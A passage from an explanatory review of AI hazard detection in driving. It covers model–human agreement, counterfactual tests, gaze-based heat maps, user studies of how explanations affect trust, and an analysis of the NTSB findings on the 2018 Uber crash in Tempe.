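With chance agreement at about 51%, kappa is (0.82 − 0.51) ÷ 0.49, or 0.63. Researchers usually consider that moderate to good, but people still disagree with each other on many windows, and any label a model gives those windows must differ from somebody's.

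The raters also disagreed with the annotated onsets. On 29% of the 120 DADA clips they rated, at least two of the three warned before the marked onset. The figure is 52% if one rater is enough and 14% if all three have to warn. At least two raters also warned early on 10% of the hazard-free clips, so not every early warning reflected a real hazard. The difference of about 19 percentage points still suggests that annotators often mark the onset after attentive viewers have noticed the danger. If so, a benchmark that accepts only warnings between the onset and the accident would penalise a model for warning as early as those viewers, and would give full credit for a warning that comes too late to use.

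Some models are inconsistent from one run to the next. When Vasileva submitted 801 windows a second time, kappa between the two sets of warnings was 0.93 for GPT-6 Astra but only 0.54 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.51 for Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL. The last two were less consistent between runs than the raters were with one another.

### Did the hazard cause the warning?

A model can warn at the right moment because the junction is busy, without responding to the motorcyclist who is about to hit the car. Vasileva tested for this with counterfactual pairs. For each of 207 accident clips, a video editor made one version without the road user who caused the accident and another in which that road user only changed colour. Both versions are edited in the same place, so if the model gives fewer warnings when the road user is missing than when they are recoloured, their absence should be the cause.

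Half a second before the accident, erasing the road user lowered the warning rate by 16 percentage points for Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL and by 62 for GPT-6 Astra, with the other models in between. Recolouring the road user made no clear difference.

The editor didn't always do its job. Two people inspected 100 of the clips frame by frame, and Vasileva settled their disagreements. The road user was gone in 81 clips and still there, or replaced by another, in 19. A new observer who hadn't seen the originals then watched the edited clips and decided whether to warn:

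| Model | Drop in warnings, 81 successful edits | Warnings left on those 81 | Of these, shared by the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77 points | 10 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69 points | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 points | 25 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 52 points | 10 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41 points | 31 | 2 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 17 points | 8 | 0 |

The 19 failed edits serve as a control. The software altered these clips too, but the dangerous road user remained visible, and no model's warning rate fell by a statistically significant amount. Nineteen clips can't rule out a modest effect, but they make it unlikely that the editing itself caused the drop in warnings after successful edits. In 33 of the 81 successful edits, the software also changed other parts of the scene, usually by erasing more road users. The drops were similar, and mostly slightly larger, in the 48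 clips where it did not.

The observer warned on only six of the 81 clips, four times because of the camera car's own leftover movements. Claude Opus 5.5 warned on 25 and GLM-5.3-Flash on 31, mostly when there was no danger that the observer would have acted on. Vasileva attributes these warnings to the oversensitivity both models also showed before the onset. That is the most likely explanation, although the only observer may have missed a danger in a few of these clips.

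The early warnings look somewhat better in this test. One second before the onset, erasing the road user lowered Opus's warning rate by 18.5 percentage points, from about 55%. Roughly a third of its early warnings therefore depended on the road user who later caused the accident, and the true share is probably higher because some edits failed. For GPT-6 Astra, which warned much less often at that point, the share was about half. So Opus sometimes detected the danger early, but a driver couldn't tell those warnings from the rest.

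Each model also gave a written reason. When the erased road user wasn't a car, Vasileva looked for warnings that still mentioned the same kind of road user, such as a motorcyclist. Of 26 such warnings inspected frame by frame, only two mentioned someone who wasn't in the picture. In most of the others, the editor had failed to remove the original road user or another of the same kind was in view. So the models rarely invented a road user, even when they warned without good cause.

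### Comparing heat maps with drivers' gaze

Researchers have also compared where a model's heat map is bright with where people look. Karim, Li and Qin (2020), in *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, trained a network to predict crashes from dashcam video and recorded the gaze of 12 volunteers on 100 clips. They rescaled each heat map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then scored it by its average value at the points where people had looked. A score of 0 means the map was no brighter at those points than elsewhere.

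Grad-CAM's maps scored 1.23 on clips with an accident and 0.50 on clips without one, while EigenCAM's scored 0.10 and 0.04. Karim and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM explained the network better, but the score, like the pointing game, measures agreement with people rather than with the network.

Gaze isn't a complete record of a person's reasons either. *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards* (Wee, Song and Wolfe, 2026) discusses errors in which people look straight at something and fail to notice it. Karim and colleagues also acknowledge that a person looks at one spot at a time, while a network processes the whole frame.

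Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, recorded the eye movements of people searching street scenes for vehicles. They then tested how faithfully the resulting gaze maps explained two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN. In the insertion test, the gaze maps usually scored better than the detectors' own gradient-based maps, although the viewers knew nothing about the detectors. In the deletion test, the gaze maps scored better for YOLOv5s but not for Faster R-CNN.

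Liu and colleagues suggest that people and detectors use similar features to find vehicles. Their result may owe as much to the poor quality of the gradient maps as to shared features. The gradient maps were patchy and, for Faster R-CNN, covered in a grid pattern. A smooth map centred on the vehicles would restore most of the useful pixels early in an insertion test, whether or not it was based on human gaze. Within single images, a map's similarity to human gaze poorly predicted its faithfulness. Similarity had a correlation with the insertion score of 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN, and its correlation with the deletion score was close to zero.

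#### What happens just before an accident

In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) later examined how the comparison changes as an accident approaches. They cut 100 DADA videos, half of them with accidents, into overlapping two-second clips. Thirty drivers and five vision-language models predicted from each clip whether an accident was about to happen. The drivers' F1 score rose from 0.46 on the earliest clips to 0.88 on the last, which ended half a second before the event. Gemini 2.5 Flash began at 0.54, ahead of the drivers, but reached only 0.62. These are 2025 models, and in Vasileva's test the best models' ratings rose almost as much as people's when a hazard appeared.

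To compare attention, they made heat maps for the three models whose internals they could inspect. They ranked seven kinds of region, such as vehicles, people and road surface, by how brightly each map lit them, and did the same for the drivers' gaze. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Seven kinds of region form 21 pairs. If 16 pairs are in the same order and five are reversed, tau is (16 − 5) ÷ 21, or 0.52. At every stage, InternVL-3, the best of the three models, agreed with the drivers less than the drivers agreed with one another.

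But closer agreement with human attention seldom came with better predictions. Ryu and Wallraven compared each model's more and less accurate results under six conditions. The more accurate results matched human attention better in only one condition, which involved ordinary driving, and not in the accident videos. *Seeing What Matters* (2025), a virtual-reality study, found that as an accident approached, models predicted the outcome better but their attention matched people's less.

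When agreement is low, the model may be using different evidence from people, or the heat map may be showing the model's evidence inaccurately. The study doesn't separate these two explanations. High agreement is also ambiguous, because "vehicles" can rank first for both the driver and the model when the driver is watching a van that is blocking a cyclist and the model is responding to a parked taxi.

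Some newer studies test whether a model can predict where people will look, instead of using heat maps. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.515 between GPT-4o's predictions and real gaze. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models could predict people's gaze even when the object they were searching for wasn't in the picture. This might help a car predict where a hazard could emerge, though the method still needs testing on moving scenes. These results also mean that a model can produce a convincing map of human attention when prompted, regardless of what caused it to label something a hazard.

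### Should explanations imitate human attention?

Training a driving model to look where people look may make its explanations easier to follow, because they would highlight what people would have looked at themselves. In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 people driving in a virtual-reality simulator, 1.2 million frames in all, and trained a network to predict their gaze. They used these predictions to guide the attention of a driving model as it learned by trial and error. The guided model learned faster and handled unfamiliar scenes better. In a survey of 80 people, respondents found its attention and decisions easier to understand than those of existing approaches.

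An explanation map that resembles human gaze can hide the evidence the model actually uses. Suppose a detector relies on the stripes of a zebra crossing to find pedestrians, while drivers look at the pedestrian. If engineers train the map to match the drivers' gaze, any highlighting on the stripes counts as an error. Training will then tend to remove that highlighting, which engineers need in order to see that the detector relies on the stripes.

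How serious this problem is depends on what the training changes. Liu and colleagues adjusted only the explanation method, using human gaze to choose eight numbers that set how it weights and blurs the detector's internal signals. With so few numbers, shared by all images, the method can't learn to add a highlight to each pedestrian. A large network trained to produce human-looking maps could produce misleading ones far more easily. For the vehicle detectors, the new maps resembled human attention more closely and generally did better on the faithfulness tests. For image classifiers, they looked more human but were usually slightly less faithful.

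Zhuang and colleagues changed the driving model, so a more human-looking attention map may reflect a real change in what the model uses. This still needs checking, because information can reach the decision by routes that the map doesn't cover. *DRIVE* (2021) describes a simple check on an accident-prediction model that also learned from drivers' attention. Replacing the attention map with a uniform one, or inverting it so that bright regions became dark, made the predictions worse, so the map evidently affected them. But inverting the map is a crude disruption, and neither change shows which highlighted region led to a particular warning.

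A guided map that passes the deletion and insertion tests may be better for a passenger. An engineer looking for a fault should also keep the unguided map, because the places where it differs from human gaze are often worth investigating.

### Unfamiliar roads and poor images

What counts as a hazard also depends on local traffic. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, note that button-press tests may fail to distinguish novices from experienced drivers in developing countries, where people encounter hazards more often. Viewers who see motorcycles weave between lanes every day may notice one in the test and still not press the button.

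*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 images of roads in Bangladesh, with rickshaws, informal crossings and roadside markets. The models judged correctly whether a hazard was present in 88.0% to 89.2% of images, but always answering "yes" would have been correct in 89.0%, the share of images that contained a hazard. No model named the main hazard correctly in more than 38.2% of images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose rickshaws or similar vehicles in 426 images, although the annotators chose them in only 205.

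The models classified the timing of the hazard correctly in 1.6% to 12.4% of images. Annotators had labelled 404 of the hazards "latent", meaning that danger might develop later, as when a bus blocks the view. Always answering "latent" would have scored 80.8%, but MiniCPM-V-4.6 called every hazard either immediate or both immediate and latent. Part of this disagreement may be about how to separate "latent" from "immediate", which is hard to judge from a single photograph with no speeds.

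The severity results are more worrying. InternVL3-8B had the best overall accuracy, 61.2%, but identified none of the 58 high-severity cases and mostly answered "medium". If the model had also given a numerical risk score, and had scored those 58 scenes above the others, engineers could fix the problem by moving a threshold.

The human data in this comparison are weaker than in Vasileva's study. Four students labelled the images, one student per image, and two of the four reviewed the whole set. Al Maruf and colleagues therefore report no measure of agreement, and nobody knows how often a second local driver would have chosen the same labels.

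Hazard labels can also change when the scene doesn't. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, used CLIP, the image-text matching model, to compare 2,000 road images with two sets of phrases:

hazard score = best match with a hazard phrase − best match with a safe phrase

The image counts as hazardous if the score is above zero. For example, the image of our pedestrian might match "a pedestrian crossing the road" at 0.27 and "a clear lane ahead" at 0.25, for a score of 0.02. If motion blur lowers the first match to 0.24 and doesn't change the second, the score falls to −0.01 and the hazard label disappears, although she is still in the lane.

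Richards degraded the images in seven ways, and the label changed in 14.4% of cases on average. Motion blur changed 24.2% of labels, mostly from hazardous to safe. Covering part of the image changed 17.8%, mostly from safe to hazardous. The images had no correct hazard labels to compare against, so a change isn't always an error, and heavy fog or a blocked view can be a good reason for caution. But blur gives no reason to think the road has become safer. If a model disagrees with a driver about a blurred frame, a useful first check is whether they agree on a sharp version.

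### Who is wrong when they disagree?

Suppose a model warns about our pedestrian once stopping for her requires 2 m/s² of braking, while the driver becomes concerned at 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, the model warns when the car is 48 metres from her, and the driver becomes concerned at 32 metres. Neither has misjudged the scene. They rank situations in the same order and differ only in their threshold, so a developer can make them agree by moving the model's. Gemini 4 Argon comes close to this case in Vasileva's results. Half a second before the accident, it warned on 66% of clips and people warned on 84%, but its risk ratings were not reliably lower than theirs. Where to set the threshold depends on how many false alarms drivers will tolerate to get earlier warnings.

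The model is probably at fault if it still gives a warning after the supposed hazard is gone and nothing else in the scene looks dangerous, as was true of many of the warnings that remained from Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3-Flash. It is also a bad sign if the model's answer changes when it is given the same frames again, or if it gives no warning when every rater does. A missed warning is a worse sign if the model's risk rating is also low, because changing the cut-off for warnings wouldn't help much.

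*A Gaze Data-based Comparative Study to Build a Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) found that a model anticipated crashes about a second earlier than drivers did on average. To check whether an early warning was justified, an investigator would test whether it disappears when the road user is erased, and whether measured positions and speeds already pointed to a collision. Whether a crash followed is weaker evidence, because a model can warn about a parked van seconds before a motorcyclist hits the car, and a driver who heeds a good warning can prevent the crash that would have confirmed it.

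In other cases the raters disagree with each other, and the recording can't show who is right. If two of three raters would warn, a benchmark that records only "hazard" will mark a model wrong for agreeing with the third. Keeping all three answers avoids this and lets developers concentrate on the clips where the model disagrees with all three raters.

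## Do explanations help the people who see them?

An explanation can be faithful to the model and agree with a careful driver's judgement, yet still not help the person who sees it. It may arrive too late or take too long to read. It may also persuade someone that a wrong hazard label is right. Tests on models can't reveal these problems, so researchers have to study what people do with explanations.

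### What would count as help?

Studies measure help in several ways, and each measure can mislead:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the car's next action | Stop a video, ask what the car will do, and compare the answer with what it did | On easy roads, people guess well without help |
| Noticing a missed or false hazard | Include known errors and count how many people report | People who expect errors look harder than usual |
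| Taking over in time | Record when the driver brakes or steers, and the time to collision at that point | Needless takeovers look like quick ones |
| Awareness of the scene | Blank the screen and ask what was there, or ask people to rate their own awareness | People can feel better informed without knowing more |
| Workload | Use a questionnaire or a second task | A low score may mean that people have stopped paying attention |
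| Trust that matches reliability | Compare how often people rely on the system when it is right and when it is wrong | A questionnaire about trust doesn't measure the match |

Time to collision is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For our pedestrian, 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the time to collision is 2.2 seconds.

### Why higher trust is not success by itself

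An explanation can increase a driver's trust in a wrong prediction. Suppose our pedestrian is standing at the kerb and the system wrongly predicts that she will stay there. It gives her no hazard label, and the screen reads "Pedestrian waiting for car to pass". This fits what the safety driver can see, so the driver moves a foot away from the brake, and then the pedestrian steps out. A questionnaire given a minute earlier would have recorded the driver's extra trust as a benefit of the explanation, even though that trust made the driver less ready to brake.

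Some invented figures show how this can happen on a larger scale. Assume that 90% of a system's hazard labels are right and that people see one of three displays:

| Display | Rely on right labels | Rely on wrong labels | Average reliance | Wrong labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Persuasive explanation | 85% | 85% | 85% | 15% |
| Informative explanation | 85% | 30% | 80% | 70% |

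The persuasive explanation makes people rely on the labels most, so it would probably score highest on a trust questionnaire. It also raises the share of correct decisions from 58% to 78%, because most labels are right. But it leads people to catch fewer than half as many wrong labels as they do with no explanation.

A displayed confidence score can also change how much people trust a car, even when the car behaves the same way. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, had 26 people cross a virtual street at night in front of a driverless car. In some trials, a screen on the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with a made-up confidence of either 90% or 20%. People viewed the car more favourably when the number was higher, although it braked identically and stopped every time. A detector's real confidence score could mislead people in the same way, since it may not be a true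 probability.

### From spoken messages to coloured objects

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested spoken explanations on 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 12-kilometre course in a car that braked by itself for sudden obstacles. About a second before it braked, a quarter of them heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), a quarter heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a quarter heard both, and the rest heard nothing.

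Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both that and the reason, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave the work to the car. Students who heard a reason also rated the car higher, by a little over half a standard deviation. The combined message led to the safest driving but apparently made people more anxious, though the published averages for emotion don't fit the paper's description of the scale. Running over the edge of the road was the only one of six driving measures to show a clear effect. The messages were always correct.

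Uncertainty displays show drivers when the car may be wrong. Helldin and colleagues (2013) displayed the system's uncertainty as a row of bars. Drivers who saw the bars took over sooner but trusted the automation less. A trust questionnaire would count that as a failure, but lower trust is the right response to a system that is often unsure. Beller and colleagues, in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, instead displayed a simple symbol when the system reached its limits. The symbol also improved takeovers, leaving drivers more time before a collision when the automation failed, but drivers who saw it trusted the automation more.

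In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) coloured in the road users and signs that a car had recognised, as if on its windscreen. In an online study, 32 people watched a simulated drive with perfect colouring. Their self-rated situation awareness averaged 16.3 without the colouring and 19.6 with it. Average trust was 4.3 without it and 5.2 with it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The team then applied a real recognition model to video of a real street, where the colouring flickered and contained mistakes. Among 41 new participants, self-rated awareness rose from 16.6 to 21.0, but trust stayed at 3.3.

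On average, participants in the second study rated the car's recognition as better with the flawed colouring than without it. The display worked as intended for at least one participant, who wrote, "Without any visualization I definitely trusted the system more (over-trust)." The simulation also asked participants to estimate how far away the car could recognise objects, a question with a correct answer. The colouring made no significant difference to their estimates, even though they felt more aware with it.

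Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, ran their experiment in vehicles on real roads, using mixed-reality displays. Passengers saw what the car had perceived, what its model was attending to, or both, either constantly or only in risky moments. Showing what the car perceived improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and awareness without adding mental effort, even when the display gave no reason for the car's actions. So an outline around a pedestrian may make passengers feel well informed even though it doesn't show whether the car will brake.

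### Do the effects last?

Most of these experiments involved a single session, but Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch a morning and an evening drive on each of three days (*Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, 2025). Real models coloured the road users and placed a symbol above each pedestrian showing whether they were likely to cross. Trust rose from 3.43 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, about half a standard deviation, while self-rated awareness didn't change.

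The same models ran on all three days, so their reliability hadn't improved. People may have learned how the car behaved, or they may have relaxed because nothing bad happened. Everyone saw the display, so the study can't separate the display's effect from the effect of familiarity.

In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tested software that adjusted the display to suit each of 74 participants. It changed up to 16 settings, such as the transparency of the coloured objects, in response to the person's ratings. Among participants whose displays kept adjusting over three days, trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, and mental workload fell from 7.3 to 4.4 on a 20-point scale. These participants gave better ratings overall than those whose displays stayed fixed after the first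 day.

This is a good way to build a display that people like. But the optimiser was designed to raise ratings that included trust and perceived safety, and every outcome was subjective. It could therefore learn to make a display more reassuring even if the car were missing pedestrians. A safer target would also include the number of system errors that users catch.

### Visionary Co-Driver

*Visionary Co-Driver* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, could help drivers notice roadside pedestrians who might step into the road. The system converts detections into a written description of the scene, and a language model picks out the risky pedestrians. The display then puts yellow corners around them. Each marker shrinks once an eye tracker detects that the driver has looked at it.

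The team recruited 41 drivers and had usable data from 36. The drivers watched clips with three versions of the display. When the screen went blank, they answered questions about the risks they had seen:

| Display | Correct about pedestrians | Correct about all objects |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, time and route only | 55% | 60% |
| Red triangles on threatening vehicles | 60% | 61% |
| Visionary Co-Driver | 67% | 61% |

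This is better evidence than people's ratings of their own awareness, because the questions had right answers. The gain for pedestrians was statistically significant, but there was no gain across all objects. The drivers averaged under two years of experience and about 400 kilometres a year, so experienced drivers might benefit less. Workload averaged 10.2 with the basic display, 6.1 with the triangles and 9.9 with Visionary Co-Driver. The paper calls these differences not significant, although its test gives *p* = 0.02.

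The researchers used recorded video, which also removed the system's delay. The original version needed 16.8 seconds to process two seconds of video, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 233 metres. Xiang and colleagues estimate that newer components would cut the processing time to 2.3 seconds, the same delay as Alpamayo 1.5's and still too long for the pedestrian in our example. In a separate test, the detector missed 43% of the pedestrians, many of them far away. Drivers might look less carefully at people without a marker, but the experiment did not test this.

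### What happens when the explanation is wrong?

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave people wrong explanations. Online, 232 people watched simulated drives in which the car always drove correctly. They saw each scene three times, with a correct explanation ("Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"), a wrong reason ("cyclist" instead of "pedestrian"), or a wrong action as well ("Merging right"). Their average answers were:

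| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

People lost confidence in the driving even though only the words had changed. Their confidence fell by about another half a point when the stated action would have caused a crash if carried out.

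Whether they were right to lose confidence depends on how the car produces its explanations. If the word "cyclist" comes directly from the detector, it is evidence that the detector has confused two kinds of road user, which could affect how the car drives at the next junction. If a separate language model wrote the sentence, the mistake may have nothing to do with the driving. Passengers usually can't tell which is the case, so a badly worded explanation can damage their trust in a car that drives well.

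The errors in this study were probably easier to catch than most, because participants could see the road user for themselves and compare three explanations of the same scene. Kaufman and colleagues mention a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believed the system anyway. Jansen and colleagues cite evidence that a display of detected vehicles builds trust only when people can check it against the road. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, people cannot make that check until she appears.

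### Which form, and at what moment?

Highlighted objects suit a quick glance because the driver doesn't have to match words to the scene. The highlights needn't cover everything. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* reports that colouring only selected types of object usually worked as well as a realistic view, and sometimes better.

A display can also show the car's planned path as a line. If the line ends before the pedestrian, the driver can see that the car plans to stop. Colley and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work in which showing the car's own path increased trust, while showing other road users' predicted paths increased mental workload. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, also found that people rated displays of predictions worse than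 the other kinds. This is a problem for hazard labels, because whether the pedestrian is a hazard often depends on predicting where they will go.

Speech leaves the driver's eyes free, and people who can't see a display need it. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, tested three amounts of sound and speech on 35 people, 12 of whom had visual impairments. Adding information about the car's manoeuvres and route to basic safety sounds improved trust, but also describing sights and the destination brought little further improvement.

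The timing of an explanation matters, as well as its form. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) examined explanations given before or after the car acted, and a car that asked permission. The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* reports that explanations increased trust only if they came before the action.

Studies disagree about whether people want explanations in dangerous moments. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, collected ratings of how necessary an explanation was for 1,103 driving clips. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) summarises their result as a preference for explanations in near-crashes and emergencies. Jansen and colleagues cite an experiment by Ha and colleagues in which people preferred no explanation in high-risk scenes. Both findings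 could hold if people want to know the reason but can't take it in while the danger lasts. In that case, a car could highlight a pedestrian before braking and give the reason after it has stopped.

### Seconds for the driver, hours for the engineer

A safety driver has less than the 2.2 seconds to collision in which to act. If the car can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h. With our pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the driver has to start braking within the first 18 metres, which the car covers in 1.3 seconds. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that is enough time for about three words. "Obstacle ahead" fits, although the driver still needs time to react. "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", the safest message in Koo and colleagues' experiment, takes 2.8 seconds, so the car would reach the pedestrian before the message ended.

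When a pedestrian is close, the driver can use a highlighted object and a sign that the car is braking, but not a list of concept percentages or a heat map that needs interpretation. Longer explanations have to come while the pedestrian is still far away or after the event.

An engineer has hours to study the same 1.3 seconds, so she can use slow methods such as D-RISE and edited scenes. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) similarly distinguishes explanations for ordinary users from technical ones that let experts adjust a model. The car should therefore record far more than it displays. It should also store the exact message the driver saw, so the engineer can check whether it was true.

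### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because some use displays that never make mistakes. A scripted explanation is always right, so trusting it more does no harm during the experiment. In Colley and colleagues' 2021 work, trust seemed to rise in the study with perfect colouring but not in the one with a real model's output. The two studies also differed in their participants, streets and camera positions, so the model's mistakes may not fully explain the difference in trust.

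The setting also affects what a study can test. People watching a video at home can't be hurt and don't have to steer. Road tests are more realistic, but researchers can't let a car drive at a pedestrian to test whether the driver notices. Real roads are therefore better for studying comfort and ordinary workload, and simulators are better for studying failures. The CW-Net road tests included surprising stops, but with only one safety driver.

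Questionnaire results and behaviour can also point in opposite directions, as they did for Helldin and colleagues. Jansen and colleagues describe the reverse case, an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues in which explanations of causes helped people predict the car's actions but did not directly increase trust, so measuring only trust would have missed the benefit. Explanations also work differently for different people. *When2Talk* (2026) lists perceived risk, culture, driving difficulty and whether the person is busy with something else among the influences on how people judge them.

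### An experiment that counts caught errors

A better experiment would include wrong hazard labels and wrong explanations, and score whether people catch them. Researchers would need to know the true reason for each label. The simplest way to ensure this is to build a system with a known flaw, such as one that flags any upright object at a zebra crossing. It would correctly flag a pedestrian on the crossing, raise a false alarm for a litter bin beside it, and miss a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars elsewhere.

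Three groups of 100 people would each supervise 60 short drives in a simulator. One group would see only the hazard labels. Another would also see the true reason, for example "upright object at crossing" or, when the system flags nothing, "no upright object at crossing". The third would see a plausible but false reason of similar length, such as "person about to cross" or "no one about to cross". The CW-Net online study had no group that saw false reasons.

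For the two groups with explanations, the drives would include:

| Drives | Hazard label | Explanation | What the person should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Right | The group's usual kind | Let the car act |
| 4 | Right | Names a cyclist instead of a pedestrian | Let the car act, but report the explanation |
| 4 | False alarm for a litter bin | The group's usual kind | Override the braking |
| 4 | Missed pedestrian | The group's usual kind | Brake |

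The main score would be *d*′, the sensitivity measure used earlier for hazard perception. Here *H* is the share of wrong labels that people override, and *F* is the share of right labels they override. In the invented example near the start of this section, the persuasive explanation scores 0, the same as no explanation, because people rely equally on right and wrong labels, while the informative one scores about 1.6. A display that only makes people more trusting would lower both *H* and *F* without improving *d*′.

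Researchers would count reports of the cyclist error separately, because someone can notice the wrong word and still correctly let the car brake. For missed pedestrians, they would also record the deceleration needed to stop in time from the moment the driver first brakes. At 50 km/h, a driver who starts braking 25 metres away needs 3.9 m/s², and one who starts 12 metres away needs the full 8 m/s².

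With eight wrong labels per person, each group would see 800 in total. If people caught half, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be alike. An error rate of 8 in 60 is still far higher than a safety driver should meet on the road. People who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, so a longer version of the study could spread the same eight errors over several days. Repeating the study with a more reliable system would show whether people trust that system more, as they should.

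At the end of the study, participants would look at new scenes and predict which hazards the system will miss. Those who had seen the system's true reasons could work out that it will miss a pedestrian who crosses away from the crosswalk stripes, while those who had read "person about to cross" would have to learn this from the system's mistakes.

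## What can engineers, investigators and regulators check?

Investigators of a real crash have to work from what the car recorded and what the company discloses, and can't plant a known flaw in the system. The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is an unusually well-documented example. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself at night, with a safety driver at the wheel, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

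### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs how the system labelled the woman, using data that Uber supplied:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
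| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors first detected her when the car was about 110 metres away, and braking at 1.8 m/s² would have stopped it in time. But the system did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

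Two design rules explain why. The system gave each object a goal according to its label, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, while an "other" object had no goal and would stay where it was. And whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, though those positions were the best evidence that she was walking across the lanes. Even when a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the system still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, so a steady wrong label might not have saved her either. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

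The system planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. It then held back its braking for one second, a delay called action suppression, which Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, so by design it sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown. The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

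### Which delay mattered most?

The log also makes it possible to estimate the effect of each delay. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² but could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Under those limits, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was that far from her about 2.2 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction before then would have left room to stop.

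At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. Removing the one-second delay, called action suppression, would have left most of the problem in place. It would have lowered the impact speed only from 63 km/h to roughly 56, because the braking built up so slowly. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have brought the impact speed down to about 37 km/h.

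### Which questions the log answered

Of the three "why" questions, the log has the least information on the one about detection. It records which sensor found the woman and what label she got, but not which features led the system to classify her as a bicycle at one moment and an unknown object at the next. The published log has no scores for the competing labels. To find out more, an engineer would need the saved lidar scans and the original software, and could then remove groups of points from the scans, as OccAM does.

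Investigators could answer the hazard question much better, but not from the log alone. The log shows the label and the predicted path changing together. Investigators also needed a description of the design to know that the system discarded the tracking history when it assigned a new label.

The record of the braking is the most complete. It shows that the car slowed slightly before the system recognised the emergency because it was about to turn right at the next junction. The system had planned that slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact. Without the record, the slowdown could be mistaken for a first reaction to the woman.

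Uber later replayed the crash's sensor data through its September 2018 software. The company reported that this version would have classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, at about 88 metres, and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. The result is useful evidence about the new software, but it can't show which fault caused the crash, because Uber had changed several things at once. A version that differed only in keeping the tracking history would have been a better test of the rule that discarded it.

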